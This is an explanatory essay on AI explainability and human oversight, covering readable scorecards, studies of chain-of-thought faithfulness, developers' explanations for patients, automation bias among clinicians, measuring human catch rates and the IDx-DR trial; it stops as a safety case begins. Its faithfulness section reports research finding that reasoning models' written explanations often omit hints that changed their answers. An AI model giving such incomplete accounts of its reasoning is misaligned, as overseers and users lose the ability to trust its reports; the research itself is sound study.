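### Models simple enough to read

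*Explainability* summarises a 2019 article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. In most such uses, she thinks, a readable model can be just as accurate, though developers may have to spend more time analysing the data and choosing features. She also argues that the public can have more confidence in a readable model because people can audit it. When an opaque model comes with a separate explanation, the decision-maker has to interpret both, which in her view creates more chances to make a mistake.

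One example is the scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, one of them for a minor offence, gets one point. That is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts that she will not be arrested again. A judge can work this out by hand, and can also see that the prediction would be the same if she were 60 or had only one earlier arrest for a minor offence. The scorecard doesn't use the severity of the crime, so the judge can consider that separately without counting it twice. According to *Explainability*, the scorecard's accuracy is similar to that of commercial tools.

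The usual reply is that many problems are too complicated for such a model. People can only take in a few rules, and developers have to find features worth putting into them. A photograph of an eye has millions of pixels but no obvious short list of features. Writing a letter is also beyond any existing scorecard. A readable model can also leave important questions open. The judge can see that the scorecard has a cutoff at age 24, but not why it is there or whether it should be.

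Rudin's argument is strongest where the data are a short list of facts about a person, as in lending and parole. Lawmakers also particularly want explanations in these areas. It would be reasonable to ask a bank to try a readable model first and show how much accuracy it would lose. If an opaque model got 81% of cases right and a readable one 80%, the bank would make ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants with the readable model, but it could give all 1,000 an accurate account of how it reached its decision.

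### Why a language model's reasons need not be its causes

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can influence the answer, but parts of the question that the reasoning doesn't mention may influence the answer too.

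*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. It can include reasons the model didn't use, or leave out something that affected the answer. Most experiments have looked for omissions, because they are easier to detect. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

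*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early experiment, from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading clues, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The clues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. So an explanation may be a reasonable argument for an answer that the model gave because of a clue.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure below 20% for reasoning models in what appears to be the same study. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, and people find long explanations more convincing.

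### Newer measurements

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. According to another language model that he used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

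These models cannot safely be compared with the ones in Anthropic's study, although they look much more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and about 75% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge may have been more lenient. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. When Young used a different method, which began by searching for key phrases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For hints that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% with this method and 53.9% with the other. Users therefore cannot rely on any single figure of this kind to know how often to expect a faithful explanation.

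Some of the apparent omissions may not be omissions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence. A model that changed its answer at random would choose the hinted option about one time in three, and Young would then have counted its failure to mention the hint as unfaithful. Asking each question many times, with and without the hint, would largely solve this problem.

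Young's most important result for users is that the models mentioned the hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that he asked them to select exactly one answer, so the task gave little reason to include anything else in the final text. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer, as many users do, would usually not learn that the hint had played a part.

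### Testing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also interfere with a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several such tests, which include asking for the answer before the model has written any reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, inserting an error into it, and rewording it without changing its meaning. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, it probably didn't need the reasoning. If rewording changes the answer, something other than the meaning must have affected it. An unchanged answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it.

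Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning. They stopped the model after a given step, let it finish its reasoning 50 times from there, and recorded the share of runs that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in this share from before the step to after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about having possibly made a mistake. One had no effect on the share, while the other led the model to discover a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

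Few steps mattered this much, and language models that judged the steps from their wording were not good at identifying the important ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly shows how important a step is. They tested small models on mathematics and did not ask human readers, who might do better or worse. Their measure is also narrow, because a step scores close to zero if the model would almost always have done the same calculation in other words, even when the answer depends on that calculation.

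*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test and reports that language models' explanations do help predict their behaviour. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. A faithful explanation should improve her predictions. For example, if a model recommends refusing a loan because of missed payments, she should expect it to approve the same application without them.

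This is consistent with the experiments with hints. An explanation can correctly name the missed payments, and so improve most predictions, while leaving out that the applicant's foreign surname also counted against him. A bank would want to run both tests, because the prediction test shows whether an explanation contains useful information about the model and the hint test shows whether it leaves out a particular influence.

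*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test: researchers change the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and check whether its answer changes. A failure on this test also needs careful interpretation, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. An applicant may have both missed payments and enormous debts, either of which would be enough for a refusal. If the explanation listed only the missed payments, removing them would not change the answer, because the debts would still be enough for a refusal.

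For some questions, developers can avoid the problem with a method Young mentions, in which a language model translates the question into code and a computer runs the code to get the answer. The code is a faithful account of the calculation because the computer followed it to get the answer, but it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. The method works for calculating the interest on a loan, but not for deciding whether an applicant's reasons for wanting one are convincing.

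### What developers write for nurses and patients

A faithful explanation doesn't help a reader who can't follow it. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can write explanations for people outside their field and whether written policies help. The participants were 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Of the students on the course, 63% had experience in data science and 51% in software engineering, from internships, research or jobs.

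The students had to explain an imaginary device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The device would rate the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) based on a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each student spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the device and an explanation of an individual result. They had already completed lectures, readings and a lab session on explanation methods.

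In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Half the versions contained only one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and the other half added a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose was to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, or the policy gave no particular purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and had to comply with it to get full marks. The researchers also told them to write the general explanation for nurses and the individual one for patients.

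The wording of the policy made very little difference to what students wrote. Many reported the model's accuracy even when their policy didn't ask for it, and few named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version of the policy asked for that. They seem to have written about what they already knew. Almost all the explanations of individual results (98%) included a picture with highlighted pixels or boxes, which standard software can produce.

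With enforcement in the second experiment, students met almost every requirement more often, including the one to describe the device's limitations. But only 20% explained what personal data the device had used, and only 47% explained how to report misuse. In the first experiment, many students claimed to comply when they plainly did not, so a company's statement that its explanations follow the rules is poor evidence that they do.

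The detailed policy required language at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met this requirement, and no student met it in both explanations. Most students found this part of the task very hard. One objected that engineers should spend their time on systems rather than documentation.

### Four ways to fail a reader

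The researchers then judged whether nurses and patients could use the explanations, and found four common problems. An explanation could have more than one.

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert couldn't interpret it, or it was technically wrong | About 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations | A list of numbers for the top row of pixels |
| The reader needed to know machine learning | 88% of solutions | Unexplained terms such as "confusion matrix" |
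| The patient needed to know medicine | 22% of individual explanations | Unexplained terms such as "microaneurysms" |
| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of solutions | Accuracy for each age group, with no advice on which patients need extra care |

Enforcement significantly improved only the last of these. Students who had to write about limitations and harm were more likely to think about what happens after a screening. They could meet those requirements by adding a paragraph, but to write clearly for a patient they had to imagine not knowing what they knew.

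In almost half of the individual explanations, the student highlighted areas of the photograph without saying what the highlighting meant. A developer knows that the highlighted areas influenced the model, but a patient might reasonably think they are the diseased parts of her eye and worry more about a large patch than a small one.

A few students did much better. One listed the patient's details and diagnosis, explained that abnormal new blood vessels were growing in her retina and could lead to blindness, and ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." A patient could understand this and act on it. But the summary contained nothing about how the model had reached its result, so there is little in it to check for faithfulness to the model. It is an explanation in the broad sense, but it is much closer to a doctor's letter than to anything LIME produces.

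The medical professionals the researchers consulted wanted even less information than the better students provided. They preferred to leave out annotated pictures that patients would have to learn to read. Nahar and colleagues recommend giving the result, the personal data used, the next step and someone to contact with questions or doubts. The contact is especially useful for patients who can't judge the result themselves.

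### How far the classroom results apply

The students were doing homework, with no instruction in the disease or in talking to patients, and they couldn't test their drafts on nurses. A company that makes medical devices would usually have doctors and designers on its staff, and regulators would examine its product, so the study provides little evidence about the best that the medical industry can do. It is more informative about the many ordinary products whose makers have engineers but no specialists in explanation. Those engineers would receive a policy much like one of those in the study.

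The researchers judged the explanations themselves, and no patients or nurses read them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have been more critical than ordinary users. Two researchers usually agreed when they rated the same explanations, but patients might rate them differently. The effect of enforcement is also less certain than the effect of wording, because the researchers assigned the six versions of the policy at random but gave the enforced policy to a different class in a different semester. Those students also knew exactly who their readers were.

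The reading-level requirement has a weakness of its own. The researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so its scores can be a poor guide to whether patients will understand an explanation. "The kappa was high" scores 0.7, a reading level for six-year-olds, but few patients would know that kappa is a measure of agreement. "Your diabetes medication is unaffected" scores 19.4, a level beyond most university degrees, although a patient with diabetes would understand it. The formula is meant for longer passages than these, but it has the same limitation there.

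Some of the same researchers had met this problem in an earlier ten-week project, which Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues describe in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*. A sociology student drafted rules for explanations, and a computer science student tried to comply with them. One draft limited explanations to three lines, which made them worse because there was no room for what readers needed. When the limit was removed, the explanations became longer and easier to understand. The team concluded that developers can't tell from an explanation's reading level whether people understand it, and need to test this with users.

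### What simplifying leaves out

An explanation that everyone can understand will nearly always omit something that the model used. Suppose ten facts lowered a loan applicant's score by a total of 100 points. Her missed payments account for 30 of those points, her debts for 20 and the other eight facts for 50. "Your missed payments lowered your score the most" is true and easy to read. But if she was 40 points short of getting the loan, she would have been refused even without the missed payments. "We refused you because of your missed payments" is equally easy to read but would mislead her about what she needs to change.

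The writer of an explanation can leave out a lot without saying anything false, provided they don't present one influence as the whole cause. They can also add that other facts mattered and offer the full list on request. Martens and colleagues note that details useful to developers may overwhelm users, while a version simple enough for users may not satisfy a regulator. Because one explanation can't serve all these readers, a bank can write several, as long as they agree with one another and with the model.

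Simplifying an explanation by leaving things out is harder with a language model, because nobody has a full and accurate account to start from. Putting an unfaithful explanation in plainer words doesn't make it faithful, and may make readers more confident that they have understood the system.

### Tests before release

Developers could test explanations before release much as they test the rest of a product. These experiments suggest five checks:

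1. **Stated reasons.** Change the facts that the explanation names, run the system again, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
2. **Missing reasons.** Change facts that the explanation doesn't name, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the output changes anyway.
3. **Stability.** Generate the explanation several times for the same case and compare the results.
4. **Understanding.** Give it to the people it is for, and ask them what it means, what they would do next and how the system would treat a slightly different case.
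5. **Planted faults.** Include some explanations from a deliberately faulty system and see whether reviewers notice.

The computer science student on the sociology student's team tried something similar to the last check. She built a biased model for predicting sepsis and wrote a misleading explanation of it. Her colleagues could tell something was wrong, but their job was to look for problems in the explanation, and they could question her about it. A company should find out whether its own users would notice a misleading explanation.

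The checks need enough cases to be informative. If a bank tests 300 randomly chosen explanations for a particular kind of false statement and finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its explanations contain one. Ten patients are too few for the check on understanding. If a fifth of all patients would misread a handout, there is about one chance in nine that none of the ten would. With 30 patients, the chance is about one in 800. The developer has to repeat the checks after every substantial change to the system, because an explanation that was faithful to the old model may not be faithful to the new one.

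If an explanation fails the checks on reasons and can't be repaired, the developer should leave it out or label it as an argument for the answer. The eye-screening device could be used without highlighted pictures, because a patient has most of what she needs if she learns her result, how often such results are wrong and where to have her eyes examined.

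## Can a user's judgement serve as the safety check?

Testing before release rarely removes all of a system's errors, and many organisations count on users to catch the rest. The AI Act's requirement of human oversight is also partly based on the hope that users will catch errors. The protection users provide depends on how often they notice that the system is wrong.

### The errors that remain

The insulin example counted the dangerous doses that got past the nurses, and the same calculation works for any system whose answers a person checks. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases and the user catches a share *d* of the errors, the share of cases that still end in an error is

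*e* × (1 − *d*)

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the user catches a quarter of its errors, 3.75% of cases still end in an error. An organisation that can tolerate errors in only 0.1% of cases needs a user who catches 98% of the system's errors.

Users also overrule right answers. If *o* is the share of right answers that the user replaces with wrong ones, the total is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

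The table shows the result for a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

| System's errors caught | Right answers overruled | System's errors that remain | Errors the user adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 3.75% | 0% | 3.75% |
| 25% | 1% | 3.75% | 0.95% | 4.70% |
| 25% | 2% | 3.75% | 1.90% | 5.65% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.95% | 1.95% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time on its own. A user who catches a quarter of its errors but overrules 2% of its right answers raises the error rate to about 5.7%. Even a user who catches 98% of the errors leaves an error rate of about 0.2%, twice the target, if she overrules one right answer in 1,000.

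Some of these added errors matter less than others. A radiologist who wrongly calls a healthy woman back for another scan causes worry and expense, but one who wrongly dismisses a tumour may cause a patient's death. An organisation should therefore count false alarms and missed cases separately. The calculation also assumes that a user who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one.

### What clinicians catch

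Some of the best evidence on catch rates comes from medicine, where researchers can test clinicians on cases with a known diagnosis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

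The clinicians assessed two cases without help and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of marked-up images. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
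|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw explanations did only 2.3 points better with the biased model than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. They should have been easy to use, because according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they plainly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Ferrario and Loi give a very similar example, in which a dermatologist sees a heat map over healthy skin and rejects the program's answer. But each clinician in the study saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn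 what the markings meant.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of each doctor's eight cases.

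| | Misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice | Diagnosed both correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Other doctors | 41.7% | 17.3% |

The remaining doctors got one of the two right. On average, radiologists gave the correct diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other doctors in about 38%. If they caught errors at these rates while checking a system that was wrong 5% of the time, 2.5% of the radiologists' cases and 3.1% of the other doctors' cases would still end in an error. Some of the X-rays were difficult, and no group worked without advice, so doctors might have missed some of these diagnoses anyway.

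In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses didn't differ significantly. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust a program will catch its mistakes. The characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience, didn't predict which doctors would follow wrong advice. Many of the doctors who never caught an error performed well overall.

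Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found an even larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
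|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Neighbouring points on the scale can differ only in how soon the patient should have another scan, so a wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

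Incorrect automated diagnoses can also mislead doctors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among doctors training as cardiologists and from 86% to 27% among the others.

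All these experiments used invented or past cases, so nobody's health depended on the answer. Doctors may be more careful with real patients. But the advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, and doctors may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare.

### Advice from language models

Teaching doctors about language models doesn't reliably protect them from the models' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

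Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. The trial had no group without recommendations, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than no help.

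A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

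This is encouraging, but much of the checking was automatic. The traffic light showed physicians where to look, which works only when the other models detect the error. People planted the errors in this trial. When errors arise naturally, language models trained on similar text may make the same ones, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.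 Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Those who saw little or no explanation followed between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether any explanation they saw was correct. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed the top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

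Better advice may account for part of the gain, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The step-by-step version still did better in one statistical analysis that allowed for this, but there was no significant effect in another analysis limited to cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

The radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group, a much better rate than in most of the other experiments. At that rate, if the system were wrong 5% of the time, 1.5% of cases would still end in an error, and more would if some radiologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. GPT-4 was also wrong on only four of the 20 cases in that group, so the rate might be quite different for other errors.

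Doctors who know less about a disease gain more from advice but are less able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and further reasoning by the models did not restore it.

### Who checks, and which errors they miss

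Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in medicine, finance, defence, public administration and other fields. They looked specifically for studies of automation bias or overreliance, so their review can't show how common the problem is at work. It does suggest that professional experience and knowledge of the subject protect against it most consistently, and that heavy workloads, time pressure and answers that are hard to verify make people more likely to accept errors. Explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

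Making people responsible for the outcome may not lead them to check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, 93 participants checked the recommendations more thoroughly after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. An employer who requires a clerk to sign every decision therefore shouldn't assume that the clerk will catch more errors.

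A little knowledge of AI may even do harm. In a study of 9,000 people who identified aircraft with an AI's help, those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, and those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much. People with the most knowledge were best at judging when to rely on it. A short course could therefore move some staff from too little reliance to too much, so the employer should test them afterwards.

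People also find it harder to notice what an AI has missed than to reject a false alarm. A radiologist will look at a harmless spot that a program marks on a scan, but nothing on the screen draws her attention to a tumour the program misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

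Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias. Participants tended to accept an AI's recommendations when they agreed with what they already thought, and to be sceptical of the others. In one study, on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants were more inclined to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than Dutch teachers with similar scores. Romeo and Conti point out that the three studies don't explain why some professionals follow wrong advice they claim to dislike. But this selective acceptance raises much the same safety worry as automation bias, because a user who accepts whatever matches her own opinion will catch only the errors she wouldn't have made herself.

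### Watching a system that rarely fails

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

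The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's ineffective supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with their automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring equipment that usually works. The operator didn't lack skill, since any driver knows to brake for a person in the road, and the kind of experience that helped the doctors doesn't help someone who isn't watching.

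People find it hard to watch for rare events even when nothing distracts them. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. But Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 40 people effectively monitored an alarm system while also doing a demanding tracking task. The system was right 70% of the time, so it failed often enough to keep them alert.

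Making a system more reliable can make its users worse at catching the remaining errors. Suppose engineers reduce a system's error rate from 5% to 1%, and this causes its users' catch rate to fall from 60% to 10%. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.9%, so the improvement was worthwhile. But a safety case based on the old catch rate of 60% would put that share at 0.4%, less than half the true figure.

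AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending emails, create a similar problem when they ask the user to approve each action. Suppose a programmer receives 200 requests a day, one of them harmful. Her approval rate is 100% if she approves everything unread and 99.5% if she reads every request and rejects only the harmful one, so her company can learn almost nothing from the rate about how well she is checking. To find out, the company would have to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those she approved.

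She may also have too little information. If an agent asks to "remove temporary files" and the command would delete a folder of photographs, she can't catch the mistake from the description. Reading the actual commands for 200 requests a day, at ten seconds each, would take her more than half an hour. The company could protect her better by keeping backups and having the agent ask only about irreversible actions.

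### Independent judgements and second readers

The evidence is more favourable when people form their own opinion before seeing the system's answer. In an experiment on judging a defendant's guilt, participants who saw an AI's assessment first were much more likely to agree with its errors than those who had already made up their minds. But people can cling to a wrong first answer. Romeo and Conti describe research with radiologists and cardiologists in which some stuck to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, while others became too trusting after it confirmed their opinion. Showing the AI's advice first improved overall accuracy but made its mistakes more influential.

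When a user and a program disagree, an organisation can send the case to a second person instead of asking the user to reconsider. Suppose a doctor checks 1,000 scans for a yes-or-no finding without seeing the program's answers. She is wrong on 100 and the program is wrong on 50. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 140 scans, which go to another doctor. Both are wrong on only 5, and those errors go unnoticed. The other doctor may also make some mistakes on the 140.

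If the same scans are difficult for both the doctor and the program, more errors go unnoticed. For example, if the program makes 50 errors and the doctor is wrong on 20 of the same scans, those 20 errors go unnoticed. A doctor who instead checked the program's answers and caught half of its errors, roughly as Gaube and colleagues' radiologists did, would miss 25.

Independent reading saves no work if only one doctor would otherwise read the scans, since she still has to read every one. It makes more sense where two doctors already read each scan, as in many European breast-screening programmes, because the software could replace one of them.

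Adding more people to check the same answer is less effective than it looks. If each person independently caught half of a system's errors, it would take six people to reduce an error rate of 5% to below 0.1%. If they all saw the same persuasive suggestion, they would tend to miss the same errors, so six might not be enough.

Having more time also helps users check an AI's suggestion. In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the suggestion trusted their own judgement more, and those who had to decide quickly were more influenced by the suggestion. A tax office can spend a week on a disputed assessment, so its staff have a much better chance of finding an error than a driver who is about to crash.

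### What else a person can do

Human oversight can be worthwhile even if people miss most individual errors. A person can notice that a system is facing a situation its makers didn't plan for, listen to someone who objects to a decision, or take responsibility for it. She can also find faults that repeat. Suppose she has a 25% chance of noticing a fault each time it occurs. After 20 occurrences, the chance that she has noticed it at least once is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. If she can then get the system repaired or switched off, she may prevent hundreds of later errors.

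This doesn't help the people harmed by the earlier errors, and it doesn't work for faults the user cannot see. It justifies giving staff a way to report problems, but not assuming that they will stop the next dangerous dose.

### When a human check counts as a safeguard

An organisation that relies on a human check in its safety case should be able to show that the person doing the check has enough time, information, skill and authority, and it should measure how many errors she catches.

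| Condition | Evidence that the organisation meets it |
|---|---|
| Time | Logs show that staff spend as long on each case as a careful check requires |
| Information | Staff with unlimited time can find known errors from what the screen shows them |
| Skill | Staff judge the same kinds of case accurately without the system |
| Authority | Records show that staff can overrule or stop the system without being punished for the delay |
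| Measured catch rate | Staff catch enough known errors during ordinary work, and overrule few right answers |

The measured catch rate matters most, because staff can meet all the other conditions and still not pay attention. To measure it, the organisation could plant known errors among real cases and stop any missed errors from doing harm. If the safety case requires a catch rate of 98%, staff would have to catch 149 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they meet that rate. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, including its omissions, and should be rare enough that staff don't start looking for them.

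The organisation should also have experts re-examine a random sample of the answers that staff accepted, since the planted errors may be easier to spot than the real ones. It should repeat both measurements after several months, when staff have got used to the system, and at the end of long shifts. It could also compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone, to find out whether the human check improves decisions overall.

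If the measurements show that staff catch only half of the errors, the safety case should use that figure. To keep errors below 0.1% of cases, engineers would have to reduce the system's error rate from 5% to less than 0.2%, and even lower if staff overruled any right answers. They would then have to measure the catch rate again, in case it had fallen.

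## Can trustworthiness be demonstrated for machine-learning systems?

When users catch only half of a system's errors, its developers have to show that the system itself is safe enough. With some systems, nobody checks the individual answers at all. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the result. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the program recommends referral to an eye specialist if it finds more than mild retinopathy, and otherwise recommends that the patient return in 12 months.

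### The trial behind the device

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care practices. None had an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Ordinary staff took the photographs for the diagnostic program after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and graders at a specialist reading centre used those images to decide who had retinopathy. Full results were available for 819 people.

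| | Program found disease | Program found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, the program's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it found) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it cleared) was 90.7%. The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is entirely above its target, but the interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below 85%. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of such cases, judged by the same standard, but they examined different patients.

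At least one author worked for IDx, the program's maker, so the precautions against a flattering result matter. The company locked the program before the trial and could not adjust it afterwards. The researchers set the targets in advance. They also calculated that if the program had been wrong about all 40 people whose reference grading was incomplete, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%.

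### A short safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. "The program finds most patients who need a specialist" is a claim, and the 173 detections are evidence for it. The argument is that the clinic's patients, cameras and staff resemble those in the trial. A reviewer can accept the evidence and still reject the claim, for example if the clinic uses a different camera.

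The case below is an illustration for a clinic that wants to use the program. It draws on the trial, but the maker did not write it.

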